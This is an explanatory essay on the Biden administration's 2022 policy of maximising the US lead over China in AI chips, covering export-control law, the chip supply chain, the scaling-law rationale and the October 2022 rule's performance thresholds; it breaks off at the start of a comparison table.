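# The Biden administration's policy of keeping as large an AI lead over China as possible

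## Background: AI chips, who makes them and how US export controls work

In a September 2022 speech, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced that the administration now aimed to keep the United States as far ahead of its competitors as possible, China above all, in the advanced computer chips on which artificial intelligence (AI) runs. He said the country had previously followed a "sliding scale" and thought it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls on Technology* (Kannan and Rizvi, 2022) quotes the passage. Sullivan was talking about advanced logic chips, which do the computing, and memory chips, which supply them with data. AI was a main reason for caring about these chips, but his statement was narrower than the slogan people later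 made of it.

The Biden administration pursued this policy mostly through export controls, which require sellers to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. President Trump's second administration has since dropped some of these controls and kept others. Export controls hold a rival back only if it cannot get the goods elsewhere, so the policy is hard to understand without knowing who makes AI chips and what they make them with.

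### Why AI takes so many chips

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is, more or less, a very large set of numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the model's output fits the training examples. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished numbers to compute a response to each user's request. Both require a huge quantity of simple multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time. AI chips, also known as accelerators or GPUs (graphics processing units, after their original use), can do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor can do only a few. A large model needs far more than one chip, so developers link thousands of them in a data centre, where the speed of the links matters nearly as much as the speed of each chip.

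This processing capacity is usually called computing power, or compute. Models have tended to improve fairly predictably as developers put more compute into training, a pattern known as scaling laws. The research group Epoch AI measures compute in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip launched in 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates the compute of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. About half of the 2025 total went to research and training, and the rest to serving roughly a billion users. With a million H100-equivalents, a laboratory could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

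Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Several of them rent out their chips, so a developer who cannot buy chips may still be able to use them remotely.

Sullivan uses "generation" to mean a step forward in chip manufacturing. Chipmakers call each step a node and name it after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). A smaller number means smaller transistors, the switches that do the computing, so more fit on a chip and the same work takes less power. The number is only a rough measure of sophistication. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) says a Chinese factory using only Chinese equipment could probably manage 90 nanometres, a node that first reached the market in 2004 and is nine generations behind the leading edge.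 That works out to about two years per generation, so a lead of "a couple of generations" is about four years.

A new generation of Nvidia chips can improve on the last without a new process node, through better design, memory and links between chips. Nvidia advertises that its Rubin chips cut the cost of inference by up to tenfold compared with Blackwell, the previous generation.

### Who makes them

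Nvidia and AMD, both Californian, design AI chips but own no factories. Nvidia is much the larger. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a tally of the computing power that the main vendors shipped in the last quarter of 2025, gives it about 65%, against 5% for AMD and 3% for China's Huawei. Google, which designs chips largely for its own data centres, has most of the remainder. Nvidia leads partly because its hardware is good. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, stresses another reason, CUDA, the Nvidia software on which programmers build their AI systems. A customer who leaves Nvidia has to solve again many hard problems that CUDA already solves. Chip designers also depend on electronic design automation, the software for drawing up a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor lead that market, and all three do most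 of their work in the United States, though Mentor belongs to Germany's Siemens.

The designer then hires a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips. China's leading foundry is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, because slower memory would leave a fast processor idle. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

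Foundries and memory makers use machines built by other companies. A chip factory, or fab, builds up chips on a silicon disc by repeating a series of steps. One tool deposits a thin film, another prints the circuit pattern on it with light (lithography), another etches away the unwanted material, and others inspect the result. Five companies hold 80–85% of the world market for this equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP.

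| Company | Home | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography machines (about 83% of that market) |
| Applied Materials | United States | Tools for most steps except lithography |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition, cleaning |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating, etching, deposition, cleaning |

Lithography is the hardest of these steps to copy. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the most advanced nodes require. McGuire says an EUV machine fires a laser 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin. Each droplet turns into a plasma that gives off ultraviolet light, which almost perfectly smooth mirrors direct onto the silicon. The machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are cheaper and still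 print most of the layers of every modern chip.

A choke point is a stage that a few firms control and that a rival cannot soon replace. CSIS counts four that matter for AI: chip designs, design software, manufacturing equipment, and the components inside that equipment. McGuire considers manufacturing equipment decisive because a country that could build its own would eventually not need the rest. Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of the world market in 2023 and 14% of their home market. Fabs also rely on foreign toolmakers to maintain and repair the machines they have already bought. But the foreign toolmakers have also come to depend on China. The select committee found that Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 39% of the companies' combined revenue.

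### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power to control "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations. The purposes Congress listed in the act include preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preserving American military superiority, protecting human rights and preserving American leadership in science and technology, according to Kannan and Rizvi.

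The Bureau of Industry and Security takes exporters through the procedure in seven steps, which come down to the following.

1. The exporter asks whether the regulations cover the item at all. They cover everything inside the United States, everything of US origin wherever it now is, and some goods made abroad.
2. The exporter classifies the item by finding its code on the Commerce Control List. The code for the most powerful AI chips is 3A090, in which 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment and components. (B marks production equipment, D software and E technology, meaning know-how such as design files.) Anything without a code of its own falls into a residual class, EAR99, which consists largely of low-technology goods and often needs no licence.
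3. A country chart shows whether an item with that code needs a licence for that destination.
4. The exporter checks the buyer and the intended use. Either can create a licence requirement that the chart doesn't show.
5. If the sale does need a licence, a licence exception may still lift the requirement. Exceptions are standing permissions for defined kinds of export, and each has its own conditions.
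6. Failing that, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.

Most American exports need no licence. For those that do, the outcome depends a good deal on the standard of review, which the regulations also set. An applicant has a real chance under case-by-case review, but under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. CSIS regards a licence requirement with that presumption as a ban in practice.

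Checks on buyers rely largely on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies, institutes and individuals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began it in 1997 to warn exporters about customers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on the list. The BIS page *Entity List* explains that each entry has its own licence requirement and standard of review. The requirement can cover every item under the regulations, including EAR99 goods that anyone else in the same country could buy freely. Licence exceptions do not apply unless the entry allows them, and where two standards of review conflict, the stricter one applies.

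One weakness of a list of names is that companies can change theirs. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Honor, which Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. Huawei was on the list, but BIS did not add Honor, which resumed licensing technology from American firms.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The chips TSMC makes in Taiwan may contain no American parts. One long-standing provision of US export controls covers foreign-made goods with American content, but only above a minimum share of their value, generally 25%, or 10% for a few embargoed countries. The foreign direct product rule goes further, bringing a foreign-made item under US law because of how it is made, regardless of what it contains.

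The rule has several versions, for Russia, Iran, supercomputers, chipmaking equipment and certain firms on the Entity List. The first Trump administration used an Entity List version in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC. The version for advanced chips, which dates from October 2022, applies two tests. First, the chip must be powerful enough to fall under 3A090 or a related code, and it must be the "direct product" either of listed American technology or software, or of a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. The second test is the chip's destination, which in 2022 had to be China. As of April 2026, the text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers any destination worldwide. Even so, an item can come under the regulations and still need no licence for a given country.

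If a chip is above the performance threshold, shipping it from Taiwan to a data centre in Beijing can require a US licence even though it has never been in the United States. This applies to a chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the design files are American technology and the chip is their direct product. TSMC also makes the chip with American machines, which would be enough on its own to require the licence.

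If the designer is Chinese, the design files are no longer American, but the designer has very probably used American design software, and TSMC still uses American equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) identifies a likely licence requirement when the design files go from China to the foundry, and another when the finished chip comes back. A third arises if certain firms on the Entity List take any part in the deal. BIS applies the same reasoning to chips made in China, since Chinese fabs also use American equipment. It therefore presumes that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips involved violations, though it did not publish proof for each one, and warns that anyone in the world who even uses them without permission risks a penalty.

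American officials have no police powers in Taiwan. A foundry there obeys the rule mainly because, as CSIS points out, breaking it would risk the foundry's own supply of American equipment. The rule's force therefore depends on how hard that equipment is to replace. McGuire thinks the advanced supply chain cannot be redesigned to avoid American technology. In 2022, CSIS called the equipment irreplaceable "at least for now".

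### The officials and their offices

The largest-lead policy came out of the White House. Sullivan ran the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy across the government. Tarun Chhabra was senior director of the council's directorate for technology and national security, and Chris McGuire, who wrote the testimony on equipment, was his deputy. McGuire recalled in an interview with Mallaby, in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, that the directorate handled semiconductors, AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, and that he spent much of his time on restricting what China could get. He now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, and argues for tighter controls on equipment, so he describes the policy as a participant who still believes in it.

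BIS had to turn the aim into regulations and enforce them. Its head was Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce for industry and security, who answered to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Restricting exports is awkward work for a bureau in a department that exists to promote trade. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), under a Republican majority, observed that the Trump and Biden White Houses had both begun to exert more control over BIS, and approved. The bureau's national-security workload grew a great deal between 2010 and 2024, but its funding barely changed.

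## The sliding scale and why Sullivan abandoned it in September 2022

Under the sliding scale, the United States let potential rivals buy advanced technology once American companies had brought out something better. The idea became popular after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no great rival preparing to fight it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies had coordinated their controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview from September 2025, Chhabra recalled that CoCom did not aim to give the Soviets "n minus 2", meaning technology two generations older than the newest.

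### How the practice worked

Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer and former BIS official, explained the rules of that period in October 2022 in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022). The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its members agree on lists of items to control, and they listed an item because some property connected it with a weapon. Officials would ask, for example, whether a chip could withstand radiation, or whether a component ran at a frequency that military radar uses. The lists did not single out countries, but the United States kept a complete embargo on sending China anything designed or modified for military use, however simple. That embargo did not cover fast commercial chips with no such features.

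Because computers are useful to almost anyone, officials set a performance threshold for them and raised it as the technology spread. In 1996, exports to China needed a licence above 7 billion theoretical operations a second for civilian customers and 2 billion for military ones. By 2002 the threshold had risen to 190 billion because ordinary commercial machines kept catching up.

In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that officials had long tried to keep China at least two generations behind the leading edge in chip-making equipment. This was not working very well. The office found that China had been seven to ten years behind in 1986 and was now two years behind or less.

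Wolf remembers the controls as being about weapons, with no larger strategy, while Sullivan described an effort to stay a couple of generations ahead. Both accounts can be right, because the lists determined what needed a licence and the gap guided officials when they set a threshold or decided on an application. But since officials didn't have to defend the gap as a national goal, they never had to say whether two generations was enough.

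The commercial argument for the practice was that companies could use the money from selling products two generations old to develop the next one. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Clinton, described the old policy as "higher fences around a smaller number of items" in CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*. He worried in September 2022 that dropping it would hurt the companies the country relies on for future innovation.

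The other argument, known as foreign availability, was that an American ban achieves little if a Japanese or Dutch company makes the sale instead. Speaking two weeks after Sullivan, in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), Chhabra agreed that it made no sense to restrict a technology if others could copy it overnight or a foreign firm would simply take the market share. He thought chip-making equipment was hard to copy because reproducing it takes years and enormous expense, but he conceded that the controls needed allies to keep foreign firms from taking the sales.

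As late as 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study what AI would mean for national security, recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. The commission treated two generations as a minimum, whereas Sullivan described the old approach as aiming to stay "only a couple" ahead. The commission also wanted the United States and its allies to coordinate controls on advanced chip-making equipment. McGuire led research there before he joined the Biden administration, so some of the same people moved from "at least two" generations to "as large as possible" in about eighteen months.

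By then the test of military use and military user had a serious problem. According to Wolf, China was acquiring commercial technology to modernise its armed forces, under a state policy of merging civilian and military industry. If a civilian buyer will pass a chip or its benefits to the army, officials learn very little from knowing who the buyer is. Chhabra goes further and considers it safe to assume that such transfers happen. He dates this to when Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, disappeared from public view, after which, he says, Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services. Congress had seen part of the problem in 2018, when it told agencies to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that the traditional lists missed. But it did not define national security outside the traditional cases, and according to Wolf, neither did Trump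 nor, at first, Biden.

### Huawei and the lithography machines

The first Trump administration had already departed from the sliding scale in practice. For example, it pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its EUV lithography machines to China. Under a sliding scale, China might have expected to buy the early EUV models once better ones appeared, but the block had no such schedule. In a March 2026 interview with The Wire China, Sullivan credited the Trump administration with pioneering the kind of choke-point restriction that the Biden administration "then took forward".

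Despite the block on EUV machines, SMIC was reportedly using older DUV machines to make chips below 10 nanometres by September 2022, according to *Running Target*, an analysis Rhodium Group published shortly after Sullivan's speech. Making some chips at that level is much easier than making them in volume at a reasonable cost. Still, SMIC's progress revived the debate in Washington over restricting DUV machines too, which would have extended the controls further from the leading edge.

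The other case was Huawei. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in 2019, but this did much less harm than the department expected. Gregory Allen of CSIS recalled in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that suppliers argued that goods never shipped from the United States were not American exports. He called the episode "a humbling experience". In 2020 the department therefore used the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC. Until then the government had used that rule to enforce arms controls that many countries had agreed on. Wolf pointed out in WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* that the goods the rule now kept from Huawei were not sensitive, were on no control list and had nothing to do with AI. He said people in the field expected the government to take the rule no further, but Estevez recalled that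 officials "started using it like candy", or at least threatening to.

McGuire told Mallaby that the Biden team adapted the Huawei rule. That rule had punished one company by denying it all chips, and the new version would deny certain kinds of chip to all of China.

Sullivan has doubts about how well the Huawei measures worked. Asked in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* whether he should have squeezed Huawei harder, he replied that some of the assumptions behind the Trump-era controls, and some of the predictions about their effect, "didn't quite bear out". He compared the argument that one more restriction would have worked to the claim that real socialism has never been tried. The Huawei case showed that US controls could reach a factory in Taiwan, but it was much weaker evidence that they would hold back a determined Chinese company for long.

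### What Sullivan said, and what he left out

Sullivan spoke on 16 September 2022 at a Washington summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private successor to the AI commission. Most of the text the White House published is about subjects other than export controls. He set out four pillars of technology policy: investing in science and industry at home, attracting talent, protecting American advantages, and working with allies. On investment, he cited the CHIPS and Science Act, signed by Biden in August, which put $52 billion into semiconductor manufacturing and research. Sullivan said this was more than the Manhattan Project had cost, adjusted for inflation. On talent, he called the ability to attract foreign scientists and engineers "America's superpower".

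He also suggested that about 80% of the country's success would depend on 20% of technologies, and he named three families of them: computing (including chips, quantum information systems and AI), biotechnology and clean energy. He called these "force multipliers" because progress in them speeds up progress in many other fields. But he applied the goal of the largest possible lead only to "certain technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips". The words "such as" leave room for other technologies, but he did not mention biotechnology or clean energy there.

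That sentence comes under the third pillar, where Sullivan asked his audience to "revisit the longstanding premise" of keeping only a "relative" advantage. A country can widen its lead by advancing faster or by holding its rival back. The investment and talent pillars were about advancing the United States, while the sentence on export controls concerned China's position. Under the sliding scale, China could advance whenever the United States did, because the limit stayed a set distance behind the frontier. At Brookings, Chhabra called the new goal "absolute advantage".

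In the week before the speech, the press reported that the Commerce Department was about to restrict equipment for making logic chips below 14 nanometres, a level SMIC had already reached. From these reports and the speech, Rhodium Group inferred that the White House wanted to freeze China at 14 nanometres and would not move the limit as technology advanced. A sliding scale would keep the lead at two generations, while a fixed limit would add a generation every two years or so, turning two into seven within a decade. The lead would grow this way only if China could not get below 14 nanometres by itself, and SMIC was apparently starting to do so.

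Sullivan gave no size for the lead, since the goal was to make it as large as possible, but he also did not say how anyone would measure it. A country can be far ahead in chip manufacturing but only slightly ahead in the number of chips installed or in AI models. He named no date or condition on which the policy would end. He did not mention what it might cost American companies, an omission that Reinsch noticed within days. He also did not name China in the passage. He named it only when discussing its investment in science graduates and the conditions attached to CHIPS Act money. Elsewhere he called it "a competitor that is determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership".

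The words "as possible" also need some limit, since the United States could have tried to stop all technology trade with China. Sullivan later told ChinaTalk that the limits were the danger of retaliation, a wish to leave ordinary commerce alone, and the need to bring allies, industry and the rest of the government along. He gave an even milder version to The Wire China in 2026, when he said the theory was "don't just go one generation behind" in deciding what to sell. This is compatible with the 2022 sentence but much weaker, since a policy of selling chips four generations old would satisfy it and could easily fall short of the 2022 goal.

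After discussing the lead, Sullivan turned to Russia. Earlier that year the United States and its allies had imposed what he called the most stringent technology restrictions ever placed on a major economy. He said the restrictions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. He concluded that, beyond prevention, export controls that were "robust, durable, and comprehensive" could impose costs on an adversary and in time weaken its forces on the battlefield.

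Lessons from Russia may not apply to China, though. Reinsch observed that the allies had united against Russia in a crisis, but that China would require a longer, more carefully built strategy that they might not accept. Russia also mainly bought chips, whereas China had its own chip industry and was among the best customers of the companies whose support Washington needed. The dishwasher story can also support the opposite conclusion, because the Russian army was still finding chips.

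### A decision older than the speech

The Biden administration's plan for chip controls on China came before its controls on Russia, according to The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. Members of Biden's team had instructions to begin work on controls for chip-making equipment as early as the transition, and they soon planned to use the foreign direct product rule against China. At a Christmas party in 2021, with Russian troops gathering on Ukraine's border, Sullivan asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was already planning to do to China. The harm the controls did to Russia may then have encouraged officials to go ahead with the China plan.

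Biden approved the controls by early 2022. Officials then spent months trying to get Japan and the Netherlands to join, without much progress. Meanwhile, Nvidia was preparing to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China answered with missile launches and large military exercises around the island. One former official told The Wire China that the controls were not a response to this, but that the exercises "clarified" the need to move quickly.

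On 26 August the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Three weeks later, Sullivan gave his speech, explaining a decision that Biden had made months before and that had already affected Nvidia. The Commerce Department issued the October 2022 rule three weeks after the speech.

Rhodium Group linked this timetable to the November congressional elections. It thought the White House wanted to get ahead of the Republicans on China and was rushing to finish ambitious rules. That might help explain why so much happened between August and October, but not why Biden approved the policy at least half a year earlier or why his staff had been working on it since the transition.

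### The bet that more compute would keep improving AI

Much of the thinking behind the policy came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about the dangers of advanced AI. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, also sat on the AI commission. Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan also worked there, and all four went on to jobs in the Biden White House. When Estevez took over at BIS in the spring of 2022, Chhabra and Matheny told him over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help.

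The group first proposed less severe measures than the government later adopted. In April 2020 Khan co-wrote a paper in favour of controls on chip-making equipment, so that China would stay "reliant on democracies for state-of-the-art chips". Chinese developers could keep buying from Nvidia, and no Chinese company would be able to replace it. In August Buchanan described compute as a key input to AI and warned that the United States was running out of time to restrain China's access to it. WIRED found that by 2021 some officials no longer thought dependence was enough, because China could buy very large numbers of the best chips and nobody knew what a developer might do with them. These officials began to argue for withholding the chips as well as the equipment used to make them.

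The two aims conflict to some extent. A country that can buy good chips has less reason to make its own, and its supplier keeps the option of cutting it off later. Using that option gives the country a strong reason to make its own chips. Chhabra responds that China had already decided to do so, because the Trump administration's actions against the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE had persuaded its leaders that relying on American technology was too risky. He also sees a long-standing pattern in which China buys a technology until it can make it, then pushes out the foreign supplier. In his view, nobody could stop China's drive for self-sufficiency, so what mattered was how large an advantage the United States held in the meantime.

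The case for withholding chips rested on the scaling laws. McGuire told Mallaby that in 2021 and 2022 the administration theorized that these laws would hold, so AI would improve exponentially and compute would matter more and more. AI systems could then run military logistics, make better battlefield decisions than commanders, and give whoever had the best models the upper hand in cyber operations. He said this was why "being as far ahead as possible" seemed so important. Few people outside the AI laboratories believed in scaling at the time, and ChatGPT was not released until November 2022, a month after the rule.

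Officials had different things in mind, however. Some who spoke to WIRED were thinking explicitly of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. A few thought that a sufficiently strong system might help build a stronger one, in which case even a small lead could grow until the other side could not catch up. Others worried about particular uses, such as automated hacking, propaganda or the design of biological weapons. Some were thinking less about AI than about reports that a Chinese company had used American software to design chips that powered a supercomputer on which the army developed hypersonic missiles.

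Hindsight may have shaped these recollections. Most date from 2025 and 2026, when AI had become so important that everyone involved had reason to remember foreseeing it. The CSET papers of 2020 show that the interest in compute was real and early. But Chhabra says that when the controls came out, the point people grasped most easily was that such chips go into computers that model nuclear explosions or help design weapons. The scaling argument was harder to make to a sceptical official, and the October rule did not rely on it.

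The strongest sign that the White House took AGI seriously is an exercise that Sullivan began in 2022. He told TIME, in *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, that officials met in the Situation Room to plan for the possible arrival of AGI. They came from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They tried to anticipate the moves the United States and China would each make, then simulated how the race might go. The results are classified. Sullivan is the only source for the exercise, and he has not said in which month it started, so it is not known whether it influenced the policy or followed from it.

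In The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, Tina Nguyen asked Sullivan whether the players had ever considered a future in which companies' interests prevailed over the government's. He answered that every scenario was based on the assumption that the export controls would continue. The first Trump administration had begun moving toward such controls, and he had not expected the second to reverse course. "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part," he said.

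### Did the policy pay off either way?

McGuire told Mallaby that some of his colleagues were certain in 2022 that scaling would continue, but that he was among those who thought it only a strong possibility. He supported the controls anyway because he and his colleagues judged the return on the policy to be "very positive, no matter what".

This is a stronger claim than it may appear. Let p be the probability that scaling continues. The policy is worth having on average if

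p × (benefit if scaling continues) + (1 − p) × (benefit if it stops) > cost.

Someone who thinks p is fairly high and the first benefit enormous can easily accept this, even if the second benefit is close to zero. McGuire's "no matter what" is a stronger claim, because it requires the benefit to exceed the cost even if scaling stops. He then defended the policy for the world where AI chips matter a lot, in which he thought it was obviously good, but didn't discuss the world where scaling stops.

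If scaling had stopped, the benefit of withholding chips would have come mostly from hindering older military uses, such as supercomputers for designing missiles and nuclear weapons. Chhabra says these uses are real but too small for export controls to affect much. A weapons laboratory needs comparatively few chips, few enough to smuggle easily. Controls on chip-making equipment would still have slowed Chinese industry, which might have had some military value. But by Chhabra's account, the case for withholding chips depended heavily on AI becoming as powerful as the officials hoped and feared.

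The costs are harder to add up. Lost sales are the most visible one, though Sullivan thinks events have shown that concern to be unfounded. He told The Verge that when Nvidia objected in 2022 its market value was, he believed, under $400 billion, and that three years later it was several trillion. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% in 2022 to 13% in 2024, according to The Wire China, but Nvidia's sales there almost tripled. This is good evidence that lost sales mattered little when everyone wanted AI chips and Nvidia could easily find other buyers. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if scaling had stopped and other buyers had been scarce. McGuire could fairly reply that China would not have bought many AI chips in that case either, so the loss would still have been small. That reply does not apply to the equipment makers, whose Chinese customers wanted tools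 for every sort of chip.

Officials did consider other risks before they acted. Former White House staff told WIRED that they had worked hard to understand how China might retaliate, including whether it would target a company such as Apple or cut off critical minerals. They knew the controls might speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry and lead companies elsewhere to design American parts out of their products. In September 2022, Rhodium Group listed much the same risks as "untested assumptions" of the policy. It also listed the risk that a later, more hawkish administration would take the new legal tools much further, which the officials do not seem to have dwelt on.

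The next administration surprised Sullivan by loosening some controls instead, a risk that McGuire's assessment leaves out. He expects the benefits to build slowly, as frontier models need more chips and China's shortage becomes more painful. Several drawbacks come early, including the quarrel with allies, the lost orders and the signal to Chinese firms that they must find other suppliers. A government that abandons its controls after a few years may therefore suffer most of the drawbacks and gain only part of the benefit. Whether the policy was worthwhile depended on several presidents keeping to it, and the Situation Room exercise had assumed that they would.

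The policy also hurt people who had nothing to do with the Chinese army. The same chips can help find drugs and model the climate, and a rule that restricts chips by speed restricts those uses along with military ones. Chhabra accepts what he calls "some collateral impact" and would tolerate more of it the more transformative AI looks likely to be.

The gravest risk is war. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* (2025), the host, Nathan Labenz, compared the controls to the American oil embargo on Japan that preceded the attack on Pearl Harbor. He asked whether China's leaders might also feel that they have only a limited time to act. Sullivan replied that people who make this comparison also tend to say the controls don't work, and that it is hard to believe both. But Labenz does think the controls work, at least in the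 short term. Sullivan's other replies were stronger. He said that China's leaders seem to believe they will soon make enough good chips of their own, that a ban on the best chips and tools is much narrower than an oil embargo, and that he had seen no evidence of a decision in Beijing to fight over it. These points suggest that the risk is small. But because even a small risk of contributing to a war between nuclear powers matters, McGuire should have called the policy a good bet rather than say it had a positive return "no matter what".

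### A break with the past or more of the same?

Wolf, who had worked on export controls for about thirty years, called Sullivan's speech "a transformational document". In his account, controls had a strategic purpose during the Cold War, lost it in the 1990s, and regained it in September 2022. But they could now cover items much further removed from a weapon. The traditional question was whether a particular component belonged in a particular missile. The new reasoning was that modern weapons require advanced computing, which requires advanced chips, which require certain machines, which require people to run and service them. On this view, a machine in an ordinary commercial factory can be a matter of national security even if nothing about it is military. Wolf approved on the whole, and his approval carries some weight because his law firm's clients included many of the companies that stood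 to lose. He did not think the aim was purely economic, and he found nothing in the October rule to suggest it was.

Others saw mainly continuity with Trump. In March 2022, the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington concluded that Biden's approach to China was far more similar to Trump's than different, especially in technology controls (ICAS 2022). It found a real difference only in Biden's readiness to subsidise domestic industry. The institute was writing six months before the speech, so it could judge only the measures that Biden had inherited or lightly extended. But the people who made the new policy partly agree. McGuire says they were building on a bipartisan effort, and Sullivan says of the Trump administration's restrictions that "they started them, and we really built it out into a full strategy".

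The methods were largely Trump's. The foreign direct product rule is older, but its use against Huawei, the pressure on the Dutch and the listing of SMIC all date from his first term. The Biden administration changed the reason for using these methods and the number of people they affected. Trump's officials went after Huawei over its alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran and, many believed, to keep its equipment out of the world's 5G networks. WIRED points out that nobody needed a theory of advanced AI to justify that. Sullivan's argument applied to any good chip bought by a rival country, even if no company had done anything wrong.

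That brings the policy closer to CoCom than to anything in the thirty years between, which is why Reinsch feared a return to the Cold War. Sullivan rejects the comparison because the United States went on selling China most kinds of chip. He is right that the policy was narrower, since CoCom's lists covered far more of the economy. But for the few technologies he chose, his position in September 2022 was the one Chhabra attributes to CoCom, that an adversary should not get a good version merely because a better one has come out.

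## The October 2022 controls on chips and chip-making equipment

On 7 October 2022, three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued the first rule under the largest-lead policy. The rule restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips, supercomputer parts, the machines that make advanced chips, and the help of American engineers and companies.

Since August, Nvidia and AMD had needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China. For a month this seemed to be the whole policy, and critics reasonably objected that Chinese companies would turn to Chinese chip designers instead, giving those designers the customers they needed to catch up. CSIS accepted this reasoning but thought the October rule dealt with the problem, because foundries outside China could not legally make the Chinese designers' best chips, and Chinese foundries could not buy the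 American machines needed to make them.

### What counts as an AI chip

A chip falls under code 3A090 if it reaches two limits, one of which is for calculation speed. BIS multiplies how many trillion operations the chip can do per second by the number of bits in each operation, and the limit is 4,800. Calculations with longer numbers are more exact but need more circuitry, so multiplying by the length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. CSIS gave the limit as 300 trillion operations, which is correct only for 16-bit numbers. This score later became known as total processing performance (TPP).

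The other limit is 600 gigabytes a second for data the chip exchanges with other chips, counting both directions but not traffic with the chip's working memory. CSIS explains that this test singles out chips built to work together in the data centres where developers train large models. China could still buy fast chips for single machines, such as game consoles.

Nvidia's A100 came out in 2020. The data sheet from Nvidia gives it 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its score is

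312 × 16 = 4,992,

which is 4% above the limit. The chip's 8-bit mode gives the same result, since it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Nvidia also advertises double these speeds for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS counts only the speed without skipping. The A100's link to other chips runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The limit is 600 "or more", so the A100 needs a licence with nothing to spare.

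The H100, which was just reaching customers in October 2022, is far over both limits. Nvidia rates it at about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a score of 15,824, and its link transfers 900 gigabytes a second.

BIS does not explain how it chose the two figures. They are so close to the A100's specifications that officials probably started with that chip and set the limits just below it. A study of what weapons designers need would probably have produced different numbers.

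A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so a company could keep selling to China by offering chips that fell below one of them. Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with a slower chip-to-chip link, in early November, and later slowed the H100's link to make the H800.

### How a fixed limit widens the gap

The October rule doesn't schedule increases in its limits or tie them to the best American chip, so the gap between the best American chips and those the rule allows China to buy grows whenever American chips improve. The table compares four generations of Nvidia chips with the 2022 limits.

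| Nvidia chip | Year | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 limit | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Multiple of the 600 limit |
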